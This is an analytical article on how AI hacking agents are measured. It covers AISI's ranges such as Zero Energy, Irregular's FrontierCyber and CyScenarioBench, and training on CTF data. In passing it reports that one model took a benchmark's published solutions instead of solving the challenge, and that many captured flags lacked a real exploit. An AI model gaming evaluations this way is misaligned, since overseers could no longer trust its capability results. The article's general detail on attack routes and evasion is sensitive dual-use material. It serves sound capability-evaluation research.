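AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, show how this affects real results. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has 7 steps, according to Help Net Security. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), partial progress on The Last Ones is the share of its 32 steps completed. The model learns whether it has finished the whole task but gets no signal about its partial progress.

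In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. If each finished attempt counted as 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18. AISI reports that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These averages don't show whether a gate was responsible, because different patterns of failure can produce the same average. Seven attempts that all stopped at step 18 would suggest one difficult step, while attempts that stopped anywhere between step 5 and step 31 would suggest that the model made occasional mistakes of many kinds.

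Testers can give the model a larger budget to help find out why attempts fail. If the score keeps rising, some attempts were failing because they ran out of budget, since an agent that can't do the next step gains little from a larger one. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the April version of Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

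McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on The Last Ones, including a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. Three were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it could do no more. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint had also levelled off, at a high average but short of all 32 steps. A gate late in the chain would produce this pattern, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that restrictions in the test itself can also make a score stop rising.

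Cooling Tower is a clearer example. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI explains that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The later checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, so it could evidently do the industrial steps. The April version may have been able to do them too, or the model may have learned them in between. A tester would have to start the April version inside the industrial section to find out. AISI says that capability can jump noticeably between versions of the same model. Gating makes such jumps look larger, because one new skill can let a model reach the rest of a range.

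The difficulty of a step also varies between the two ranges. The later checkpoint succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, as on Cooling Tower, which has 7. If all the steps within a range were equally hard, these results would imply a success rate per step of about 98% on The Last Ones and about 84% on Cooling Tower.

Newer models have since moved past both ranges, and AISI has built a series of harder ones, of which Zero Energy is the hardest.

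### Getting the agent past the gate

Testers can find a gate by reading the agent's logs. Ghanem says that a flag shows only whether the agent solved the challenge, so AISI also divided challenges into checkpoints and used automatic graders to summarise where agents got stuck. These methods locate the difficult step but can't show what the agent would have done afterwards.

To find out what an agent can do beyond the step where it gets stuck, a tester has to help it past that step. Ghanem describes AISI staff giving an agent hints between its actions to learn how close it was to solving a challenge. In the ten-step example, the agent scores 2.5 without help. If the tester completes the third step for it, the agent completes an average of 5.7 of the remaining seven, which a tester would not expect from the score of 2.5 alone.

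Another solution is to test the stages separately. *AgentCyberRange* keeps its web tasks apart from its network ranges, so an agent that is poor at web attacks can still show its ability inside a network. Within each range, failing at one machine can still hide the agent's skill on later ones, because it has to use one machine to reach the next.

An agent that starts halfway along a route lacks the passwords, notes and rough idea of the network that it would have collected by breaking in itself. The tester has to decide how much of this to hand over, because too little makes the remaining steps harder than they should be and too much gives away the route.

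### Credit for an unplanned route

Even a range with one planted route may contain others. Suppose the builder of Marlow's built network forgot to change the factory password on the database server. One agent breaks into the web server, guesses that password, and reads the customer records. A second agent follows the planted route as far as the backup server but can't work out how to use the key.

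The second agent has completed three of the four planted steps. The first has completed two, or only one if the last step requires the key. So a tester who counts steps will rank the second agent, which failed, above the first, which stole the records.

There is good reason to count only outcomes. A company loses the same records whichever way the intruder came in, and a working network has no official route. An agent that doesn't know the list of steps also has no reason to complete the ones it can avoid.

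Counting only what the builder expected can also leave out real discoveries. The system described in *AgentXploit* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in the software of AI agents, found eight vulnerabilities that did not match the attack paths on the benchmark's answer list. The researchers excluded these from its success rate but reported them separately, because scoring against a fixed list can miss valid problems. In *AgentCyberRange*, agents found flaws that weren't part of the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in the popular program ComfyUI that let an attacker write files.

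However, outcomes alone reveal little when a test is hard. The agent in the ten-step example finishes 6% of the time, so it has about an even chance of failing all of its first ten attempts. No model finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, so a tester who counted only outcomes would have given every earlier model zero, even though step counts showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through.

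An agent can also get credit for something other than breaking into the network. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) describes a model that obtained a benchmark's published solutions instead of solving the challenge. Mistakes in the network itself are harder to judge. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start on Zero Energy.

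A sensible rule is to give full credit when the attack route runs through the network under test and depends on a mistake that a company could plausibly make. This rule would credit an AI that logs into a database server with the factory password, but not one that downloads the answer. Graders would have to read the logs of successful attempts to apply it, which makes grading slower and less consistent than checking whether the submitted flag is correct.

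When agents can leave the planted route, a step count measures how closely they followed the builder's plan. It still indicates progress for an agent that stays on that plan, but an agent with a low count may have been one command away from the objective on another route.

A better measure of progress would be the number of steps left on the shortest route to the goal. From the web server, the planted route to Marlow's records takes three more steps, but the route through the forgotten password takes only one. To find the shortest route, however, the tester must know every route, including those nobody planned. Testers can avoid most of this problem by measuring success by outcomes and using steps only to diagnose failures.

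### Attack trees and difficulty profiles

Some newer tests are designed to allow several routes. Irregular's CyScenarioBench uses attack trees, which are trees of steps that branch wherever the attacker has more than one way to achieve something.

Irregular divides the benchmark into three levels. A task tests one skill, such as adjusting an exploit. A path follows one branch of the tree through several steps. A campaign simulates a full attack in which the model can choose among several paths and has to recover from its mistakes.

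The levels help with gating because a model that gets stuck in a campaign can still show its other skills in separate tasks. But a tester can't simply add up the task results because, according to Irregular, models often do well on individual tasks and then fail when they have to put them in sequence or correct their own errors. The benchmark therefore also records how models fail, for instance by choosing the wrong branch or following a plan that leads to a dead end.

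An attack tree contains only the branches its builder thought of. One of Irregular's measures is how far a model departs from the best decisions. If a model found a better route that wasn't on the tree, this measure could count it as a mistake. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% and solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. It doesn't report which branches the model took, although the trees could provide that detail.

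Irregular's second system measures the difficulty of a scenario rather than the performance of an agent. *Introducing SOLVE+* presents an early version, 0.5. Before any AI model attempts a scenario, the people who designed it divide it into steps and rate each step for five abilities: finding software flaws, writing exploits, reconnaissance, avoiding detection, and deceiving people. They also rate the scenario as a whole for planning and coordination.

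Ratings normally run from 0 to 10, and each extra point represents a large multiplication of difficulty. For a scenario with *n* steps rated *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a planning score *P*, the total is

*P*/5 + ln[exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ) − (*n* − 1)].

Irregular combines the five abilities within a step in the same way, without the planning term. Because the formula adds exponentials, the hardest step counts for much more than the others. If one step scores 8 and nine others score 3, the total before planning is about 8.1. This total is the same wherever the hard step falls in the chain, and so is the agent's chance of finishing in the ten-step example.

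When the steps are closer in difficulty, their number matters more. Irregular worked through a ten-step scenario based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step, moving to a second machine, scored 3.4. The total was 5.4, including about 0.8 from the planning term.

Irregular publishes the score of every step alongside the total. When an attempt is blocked, a reader can see how hard the blocking step was and which abilities the agent had no chance to show. A zero on Cooling Tower would have been easier to interpret with step scores like these.

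SOLVE+ measures difficulty for people, though, and a step that an experienced person finds easy may stop a model. The formula also describes a single sequence of steps. Suppose a network has two routes, and the hardest step scores 8 on one and 4 on the other. An intruder needs only the easier route, but adding up the steps on both would give a total of at least 8. The evaluator would have to score each route separately, and an unplanned route would have no score.

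### Counting vulnerabilities instead of goals

Testers can avoid gating almost entirely by giving up the single objective. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the security company Ethiack, propose scoring agents on the valid vulnerabilities they report. If the ten steps in the earlier example were unconnected vulnerabilities, each with the same chance of success as before, the agent would find an average of 8.65 of them, wherever the hard one was.

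The method starts with a list of known vulnerabilities that security experts compiled. A language model compares each of the agent's reports with the list and may find several plausible matches. A matching algorithm then pairs reports with entries so that each entry earns credit at most once, so an agent can't raise its score by reporting the same flaw repeatedly. In a check on 50 reports that experts had already judged, the chosen language model made about one mistake per run.

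The list does not have to be complete at the start. Experts periodically review reports that match nothing on the list, and if a report turns out to be valid, they add the vulnerability and rescore earlier results. An unplanned weakness can therefore earn credit later, which it never could under a fixed list of steps. One of their three targets was an application from a CTF-style benchmark that normally has a single goal, its flag. They listed 20 vulnerabilities in it, and an agent that reported all of them without submitting the flag would have scored zero under the usual rules.

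Conde and colleagues tried the method on three agent programs, with 108 known vulnerabilities across the three applications. No combination of program and model found all of them in one run. Combining three separate runs nearly doubled the share that Strix found with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its results remained fairly precise. Another program, PentAGI, accumulated so many false reports with the same model that its combined score fell below its average for a single run. A success-or-failure test would not have shown this difference.

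The method suits a company that wants to find and fix as many flaws as possible. It is less suitable for estimating what an intruder could do, because an intruder needs only one working route and gains nothing from listing other flaws. The targets were also individual applications rather than networks. In Marlow's working network, an agent could report the guest log-in, the spreadsheet and the saved password, and earn credit for all three, without noticing that together they lead to the customer records.

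## Tests that plant no route

In an open-path test, the agent gets a single fixed objective and the tester can check whether the agent achieved it, but nobody has planted a route to it. AISI and Irregular both ran such tests in 2026. AISI tested agents on a company network, while Irregular tested them mainly on individual products, such as phones and databases.

### Zero Energy

AISI's range Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves when the builders have not intentionally planted one.

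The network has three Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and R&D systems. Each forest has its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Zorz lists some of the other protections: single sign-on (one log-in for many services), a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that watches individual machines for malicious activity).

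Several of these measures close attack routes that are common on working networks. If administrators do their privileged work from one dedicated workstation, they don't leave credentials in the memory of ordinary PCs. Signing traffic makes it harder for an intruder to intercept one machine's log-in and relay it to another.

The agent started on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no internet access and no log-in for any of the Windows domains. AISI gave the agent only this objective: gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems by recovering the password hash of the built-in Administrator account. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores, and an intruder who has it can often log in without the password itself. A tester can check a hash by comparing text, as with a flag, so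 grading required no knowledge of the route.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens. According to Thesis9, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that the models "blew through" its new tests the first time.

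Twelve successes in twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably higher than that. But all the runs took place on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many other hardened networks the model could break into. If it could break into only a third of them, there would still be a one-in-three chance that AISI had built one of those, and then every run might succeed.

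RangeFactory's method is biased because it keeps only the networks that its own agent broke through. AISI avoided this bias because its choice of Zero Energy didn't depend on an agent having already beaten it. Success on Zero Energy is therefore better evidence that unplanned routes exist and that agents can find them. The agents may still have benefited from assuming the task was solvable.

### Research that earlier ranges never required

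According to AISI, both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built new tools and repaired existing ones. Zorz adds that the work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems, and analysis of communication protocols.

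AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The models may have become better at research, or the earlier ranges may have given them little reason to do any. An agent that finds old software with a published flaw on Marlow's built web server can use a known exploit and move on. It would gain nothing by investigating how the server's log-in protocol works, even if it were very good at such research.

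Both explanations are probably partly true. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so having a reason to do research wasn't enough. But if planted routes can be completed with known techniques, a high score on them doesn't measure whether a model could invent a new technique. Designed ranges can therefore understate ability regardless of how many routes they contain.

The result also bears on how OpenAI rates its models. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, develop working exploits of all severity levels for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second. Success on a range with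 a planted route would be weak evidence that a model meets that condition, because the builder would have devised most of the strategy.

### The mistake in the router

The agents began with more access than AISI intended. AISI meant them to break into the network's outer machines first and use those to reach the protected systems inside. But the range's router was misconfigured, so the agents could send traffic from their own machine that appeared to come from inside the network, and reach internal services and domain controllers directly.

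In an attack graph, this mistake adds an arrow from the starting point straight to the interior. The agents still had no log-in and had to get past hardened services, so the arrow alone doesn't complete the attack. But skipping a step can greatly raise the success rate. In the ten-step example from the previous section, an agent facing one hard step and nine easy ones finishes 6% of the time. If a misconfiguration lets it skip the hard step, it finishes 63% of the time.

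Nobody knows whether the outer machines on Zero Energy would have been hard for these models to breach. AISI treats the runs as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. On that reading, the results show that the Astra models can take control of a hardened network's research domain once inside, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

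The successes still count despite the error, because companies misconfigure routers too, and an intruder who noticed such a mistake would use it. The error also does not explain the difference between the models, because it was in the range itself and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage.

The mistake also shows how easily an accidental weakness arises. Specialists built this network, considered possible attacks on it and had its design reviewed. But a design review examines the plan, so it can miss a router that somebody set up differently. Because the network kept working, nobody had a reason to look again.

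On a working network, such mistakes accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that administrators make two serious errors a year, and each has a 20% chance of being found and fixed in any later year. After five months, the network contains slightly less than one error on average. After eight years it contains about eight, and the number eventually levels off at ten, when errors are fixed as fast as new ones are made.

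Repairs may be much slower than that. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Why Active Directory weaknesses stay open for years*, links the delay to teams with only one or two administrators. But the same article describes 27 municipalities that hardened their servers in 12 weeks by working as a group. Still, a company like Marlow, with six machines, is unlikely to have five months of specialist attention.

### No planted route, but no history either

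A range without a planted route can still differ greatly from a working network. Zero Energy had no legacy clutter, no real users and no cloud systems, and AISI built it to follow good practice throughout. Removing the planted route from a range doesn't add the forgotten accounts and passwords of a network like Marlow's.

A model that can break into a hardened network can probably handle each step of an attack on a neglected one. An agent that can build its own tools to attack hardened services should have no trouble with a factory password. But success on Zero Energy may not show that a model can search a neglected network. Zero Energy is small, with a few well-protected services and none of the clutter that builds up over years of use, whereas in a neglected network the model may have to find one useful spreadsheet among thousands of old files.

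There are two reasons the search problem may be less serious. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than fifteen hours, which would be enough time to examine many leads on a neglected network. Such a network may also have several good leads at once, whereas Zero Energy was meant to have few or none. On balance, Zero Energy seems more likely to understate than to overstate how often these models would succeed on a neglected, unmonitored network, though no test has yet measured this directly.

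The results may differ when someone is watching the network. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no people or AI responding to alerts, so its results don't show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access. Even the fastest run took over five hours, whereas defenders at a water utility attacked by CISA's red team isolated the first affected machines within 20 minutes. The Hacker News reports that only one of the two organisations in that exercise detected and contained the initial intrusion, so the importance of the missing defenders would vary widely between companies.

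Some missing protections also made Zero Energy easier than a fully hardened network. AISI turned off Credential Guard because it worked badly when one virtual machine ran inside another. This Windows feature makes it harder for an intruder who controls a machine to steal the credentials of anyone logged in there. The systems also lacked Windows updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

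AISI tested all three models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do, which may be much more than a member of the public can get them to do. AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could do better with a better program around them, a larger budget or a human helper.

The NCSC interprets the findings in much the same way. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes its warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable. These are expert judgements, and the range can't provide measurements to check them because it contains no poorly maintained network.

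### FrontierCyber's real systems

Testers who want weaknesses that no range builder created can use existing products. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark does this with real systems, including phones, routers, databases and widely used software libraries. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities in them and does not direct the model to any.

Each challenge has three parts. The environment is the system under attack, with its actual software and settings. The objective is what the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file or running its own commands. The configuration is everything the model starts with, including its access, tools, information and budget. These conditions are the same for every model, so their scores can be compared even if they take different routes.

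In one challenge, the model has to build a web page that makes any browser opening it run the model's code. In another, it writes a spreadsheet file that makes the program reading it access memory it shouldn't. On a physical phone, the model starts with an app that has no special permissions and tries to steal a file from the Downloads folder. In another phone challenge, the model can attack only by sending a text message, and one model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

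Irregular hides a flag that the environment reveals only once the model has achieved the objective. This keeps the simple grading of a CTF without prescribing a route. The builder still influences which routes exist. Irregular notes that adding a browser extension or switching on a service can create or remove a route, even if nobody intended it to.

Even without planting a route, the builder can make a test easier than the same system in normal use by removing a defence, as with Credential Guard on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine (the part that runs programs in web pages) and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines such code. An attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser.

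Some challenges use an older version of a program with a known vulnerability, and the model must work out how to exploit it. Irregular labels these challenges separately because turning a known flaw into an attack is a different skill from finding an unknown one.

To record partial progress, Irregular places markers where a model should not normally be able to see them. For example, a web browser on a phone has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way around the browser's restrictions.

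Unlike a list of steps, a marker gives credit to any route that passes through its location. But an agent can also make progress somewhere without a marker. For such cases, Irregular has experts review the logs with help from a program, and it checks the program's output against the experts' grades.

Real systems also change. Once a database's developer learns about a flaw and fixes it, the old attack stops working on the latest version. Anyone can then read about the flaw, so a later model might recall the attack instead of discovering it. Irregular therefore releases dated snapshots of the benchmark that keep the challenges, software versions and grading rules unchanged. It advises against comparing a model tested in June with one tested in September, even on the same snapshot, because some flaws may have become public in between.

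This makes long-term trends harder to measure. A test network that never changes lets a tester compare models tested years apart, although it may have become too easy by then. With FrontierCyber, a tester has to rerun the old model alongside the new one.

### Difficulty without a known solution

Because Irregular doesn't know the solutions in advance, it has to predict how hard each challenge will be. It considers the code's programming language, how easy the code is to read, how closely others have examined it, and how often people have found flaws in it. It also considers the model's starting privileges, the strength of the defences and the likely length of the attack. For a phone, Irregular first rates a similar piece of software, such as a browser, then adjusts the rating for the device, the objective and the entry point.

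Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular compares two OpenAI models on the same snapshot:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 38% (86 solved) | 15% (34 solved) |

Both models solved Hard challenges more often than Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose with predicted difficulty across the first three bands, but the rates were so close together that the predictions were almost no help to Irregular in anticipating where this model would succeed. The predictions were more accurate at the extremes. GPT-6 Astra clearly did best on the Easy challenges, and neither model solved an Elite one.

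Part of the reversal may be chance. If the Medium and Hard bands had about 60 challenges each, a gap of nine percentage points would appear about three times in ten even if the bands were equally difficult. Both models show the reversal, but this is weak evidence against chance because they attempted the same challenges. Another possible explanation is that the predictions rely on properties that make software hard for people to attack but matter less to a model. For example, a model can read unfamiliar code much faster than a person.

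Irregular accepts that any single prediction may be wrong and recommends looking at the whole suite. Random errors tend to cancel out across a large suite, but adding challenges doesn't help if the predictions consistently misjudge what models find difficult, because the new challenges would have the same error.

The overall score also depends on how many challenges Irregular put in each band. If all four bands had held the same number of challenges, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 33% instead of 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol between 11% and 12% instead of 15%. This choice affects scores on any benchmark, but is harder to make well when the builder has to guess which challenges are difficult.

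A more basic problem is that some challenges may have no solution. If 50 of the 226 were impossible under the test's conditions, GPT-6 Astra would have solved 49% of the rest and GPT-5.6 Sol 19%. Both scores would be higher, but the ratio between them would stay the same. If FrontierCyber's 38% differs from a score on a range where every network is known to be solvable, part of the difference may therefore come from how the builders chose their tasks.

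For the same reason, the zeros in the Elite band may reflect secure systems rather than weak models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was just as ambiguous until the Astra models succeeded, which proved that the range could be beaten and made the earlier failure evidence about the older model. An open-path test is therefore easier to interpret once an agent has beaten it, but by then it is also closer to being too easy.

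Irregular describes this loss of known difficulty as a deliberate choice. It argues that a planted or documented vulnerability sets both an upper and a lower bound on a model's ability, because the builder knows how hard the challenge is. This slightly overstates what a planted route shows, because the builder fully knows the difficulty only if that route is also the easiest. A known route shows that nobody needs more skill than it requires, but an agent may find an easier one, such as the forgotten factory password on Marlow's database server.

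The main drawback of planting no route is that the builder can't explain why an agent failed. But success is more informative, because the agent can't have followed the builder's clues, and if it found a new flaw, it can't have remembered the solution either. GPT-6 Astra found several new flaws, including one in a widely used open-source database that let it run commands on the server.

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI reports that the same model solved a hardened network in every completed run. These findings are compatible because "hardened" describes different things in each. Zero Energy combined ordinary products with strict settings, left out some protections and gave the agents a head start. FrontierCyber's most difficult challenges involve individual products with strong defences, which may contain no reachable flaw.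 A company can still connect excellent products in a way that leaves a route open.

### Two models on five kinds of task

Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol two other sets of tests. CyScenarioBench, the benchmark based on attack trees, contains longer attacks in environments that Irregular built. The Atomic Challenges are narrower tasks in three areas.

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
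|---|---|---|---|
| Network Attack Simulation | Narrow | 100% | 94% |
| Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | Narrow | 100% | 85% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | Narrow | 52% | 51% |
| CyScenarioBench | Long, designed scenarios | 59% | 27% |
| FrontierCyber | Open path, real systems | 38% | 15% |

The models look almost equally capable on the network simulations, but GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges on FrontierCyber. Designed tasks may have hidden a large difference between the models, which became visible only when the test designers planted no attack route.

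CyScenarioBench is the main evidence against that explanation. Its scenarios are also designed, yet the gap between the two models is 32 percentage points, compared with 23 on FrontierCyber. A test with a planted or planned route can evidently still separate these two models.

A better explanation for the small gap on the network simulations is that they were too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 94% of the time, so no successor could beat it by more than six points. Counting successes per failure gives a fairer comparison between tests than percentage points. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra had 1.44 successes per failure and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.37, so the newer model's ratio was 3.9 times as high. On FrontierCyber, it was 3.5 times as high.

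The same 3.5-fold improvement would raise a score of 94% to only about 98%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 85% on vulnerability research to about 95%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both narrow tests, so the results are compatible with an improvement at least as large as the one on FrontierCyber, but scores capped at 100% cannot measure its full size.

On evasion, by contrast, both models scored near 50%, which left plenty of room for improvement. A 3.5-fold improvement would have taken GPT-6 Astra to about 78%, but it scored 52%. The newer model therefore seems to have become better at finding and combining weaknesses, but not much better at staying hidden. FrontierCyber's challenges don't yet pressure the model to avoid detection, so a large gain there is weak evidence of success on a defended network.

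Open-path tests can also be so easy that they fail to separate models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so their success rates are the same, although the older model took nearly three times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the same range was zero, the largest possible difference from either Astra model. Whether or not a test has a planted route, it can hide or exaggerate the gap between two models, depending on how its difficulty compares with their abilities.

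Another weakness in the comparison between Irregular's suites is that the network simulations test attacks on networks, whereas most of FrontierCyber tests attacks on single products. A model could become much better at finding flaws in a database without becoming better at moving between machines. Vulnerability Research and Exploitation is a closer match for FrontierCyber because both involve attacking software, but its challenges are narrower and evidently much easier.

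Irregular also reports the two tests slightly differently, giving the number of challenges solved for FrontierCyber and an average success rate for CyScenarioBench. CyScenarioBench has only ten scenarios, so if a model goes from never solving one to always solving it, its average rises by ten percentage points. The figures of 3.9 and 3.5 are too uncertain to show which test separates the models better.

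Scores on another benchmark changed greatly without any change in who planted the route. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have remembered some older ones from its training data. Either would be enough to produce a large gap between scores on a familiar suite and a new one like FrontierCyber.

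So the evidence supports the claim that easy tasks hid a difference between the two models, but it doesn't show that planted routes did. FrontierCyber's own challenges could provide a cleaner comparison. Irregular already labels those with known vulnerabilities, so it could report their results separately from those of challenges that require a new discovery, matching the two groups by type of system and objective. That would show how much success depends on finding an unknown flaw, but measuring the effect of a planted route through a whole network would still require testing the same network with and without one.

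## Whether skill learned on built networks carries over to networks nobody designed

AI developers use hacking challenges to train models as well as to test them, so the way a builder arranges a network can shape what an agent expects before a test begins. For example, an agent trained on Marlow Instruments' built network would learn that the office PC holds nothing useful, but in the working network all four routes to the customer records go through that PC.

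### How a captured flag becomes training

A model attempts a challenge many times, and a program checks which attempts recovered the flag. The developer can then train a model to copy the successful attempts action by action, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and makes the actions in them more likely. Designed tasks suit both methods because a flag is easy to check.

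*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that nobody checks how a model got a flag before using the attempt as training data. In 1,435 attempts by six models, the logs showed a real exploit behind only 62–87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Some of the rest were legitimate, since a model can occasionally work out a flag by reasoning alone, but training a model on the others would teach it shortcuts.

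Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, collected training examples from 658 CTF challenges in containers. Two language models solved 274 of them, and the researchers trained on 486 successful attempts from only the solved challenges, keeping at most two per challenge. Some attempts had help from a write-up, a player's published account of the solution. Qwen3-Coder solved 32.5% of the challenges with write-ups and 23.9% without them. The researchers deleted the write-ups before training, so in those attempts the new model copies the choice of a promising approach without seeing the hint behind it.

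The same team used no real machines for a related project, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They started from 6,188 write-ups. One language model played the competitor, and another, which had the write-up and the flag, played the computer and invented its replies. When the competitor kept going wrong, the simulated computer could give it a hint. The researchers found these hints crucial because the competitor struggled to capture flags without them. The process produced 9,464 attempts for training.

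RangeFactory, the system that assembles three-machine attack chains, also produced potential training data. Jiang and colleagues published 5,541 recorded attacks, 1,148 of them made with instructions for the exploits. Kimi-K3 made the other 4,393 without instructions and completed the chain in about 37% of them. The collection includes failures and records how far each attack got, so a developer could train a model on the contrast between failed and successful attacks. But every range has a known route, so the collection has no example of an agent that was right to give up on a network. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether training on these attacks improves a model.

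### Gains on other designed tasks

Zhuo and colleagues trained models on each set of examples and tested them on three CTF benchmarks whose challenges they had excluded from the training data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model they trained in both projects.

| Benchmark | Challenges | Before training | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
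| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All three | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Skill learned on built tasks clearly carries over to other built tasks of the same kind. Cyber-Zero worked about as well as CTF-Dojo although its computer was imaginary, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning how to approach a CTF rather than how particular systems behave. (Cyber-Zero also had nearly twenty times as many examples, so this isn't a fair contest between the methods.)

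Training can also make a model worse at a different kind of task. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained further on software engineering, scored 12.7% on the same three benchmarks, while Zhuo and colleagues give 23.2% for the original model. Training it on Cyber-Zero raised its score to 26.3%. The software training may only have accustomed the model to another program's commands, which would be easy to correct, but a developer who tested it only on software tasks would not have noticed the loss.

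Memorized solutions may inflate results like these. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that training examples and test challenges can come from overlapping competitions, and calls for standard ways to separate them. Zhuo and colleagues removed the overlap they knew about, but the models they started with may have been trained on published solutions. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites an experiment in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused benchmark but only 6.3% in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

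All three benchmarks consist of separate challenges, each with a flag, and the agents had at most 40 turns per challenge. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the agents can move through a network, and none of how well they would do on a network that nobody designed.

### From simulated networks towards real ones

Researchers studied transfer between networks before language models became good at hacking. Their agents were much smaller programs trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. *NASimEmu* (2023) moved one of these agents from its simulator to a network of ten virtual machines, where it broke into machines and reached areas behind firewalls.

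However, the new network followed a scenario from the agent's training, and the agent used this to infer that one part of the network probably belonged to ordinary users and held nothing sensitive. That inference suited the scenario, but on Marlow's working network it would lead the agent to skip the office PC.

Some tests described as "real-world" were similarly close to the training. *Mind the Gap* (2024) used test virtual machines with the same vulnerability as the training machine but different settings. This tests whether an agent can cope with a changed configuration, but not whether it can find a different kind of weakness.

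*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) reports that an agent trained on one network performs much worse when the layout, the services or the positions of the weaknesses change. It treats moving to a real network as a harder version of moving between simulators, because the agent knows only part of the real network. Such changes should affect language-model agents less, since they have learned from far more than one network. The paper describes these agents as quick to adapt but too unpredictable to deploy reliably.

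None of these experiments trained an agent on designed networks and then counted its successes across a sample of networks in everyday use. That would require many companies to let an AI agent attack their networks and let researchers publish the failures.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

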